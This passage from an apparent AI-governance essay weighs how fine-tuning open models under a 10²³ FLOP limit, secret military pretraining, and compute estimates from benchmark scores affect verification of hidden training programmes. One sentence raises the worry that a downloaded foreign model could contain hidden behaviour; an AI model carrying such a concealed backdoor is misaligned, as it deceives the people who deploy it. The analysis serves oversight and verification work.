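That reply is persuasive because a builder who starts with a strong free model can spend all its compute on reinforcement learning or new data, which makes a small cluster more useful. At the per-chip speed of GPT-3's training, 10,000 V100s would pass the 10²³ limit in less than five days. Reinforcement learning usually runs less efficiently, but even at 5% of peak the same chips would pass the limit in under three weeks. The relevant cluster for this kind of work has hundreds of chips rather than thousands.

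It is less clear how much such training can improve an old model. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, but computers can rarely check answers in intelligence analysis or military planning. The limit of 10²³ is also a guess, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many of their numbers are. A builder might get most of the benefit while staying below the limit.

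A military would still have some reasons to pretrain in secret. It may have large collections of radar, sonar or intercepted signals that are unlike anything in a public language model's training data. It may also distrust a foreign model that could contain hidden behaviour, or want to surpass every model it can download. Training on specialised signals could take far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, since a specialised model can be much smaller than a general one. Surpassing the best open models would take more compute each year as long as developers keep releasing better ones. A freeze would stop those releases, and secret pretraining would become more attractive as the public models aged.

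Open models also make it harder to judge a secret programme by its results. Epoch AI estimates the undisclosed training compute of some models from their benchmark scores. That method could badly overestimate the size of a builder's cluster if the builder had started from someone else's model. An inspector who found an unexpectedly good model would need to check whether it was built from a public one before concluding that thousands of chips were missing from the factory's records.
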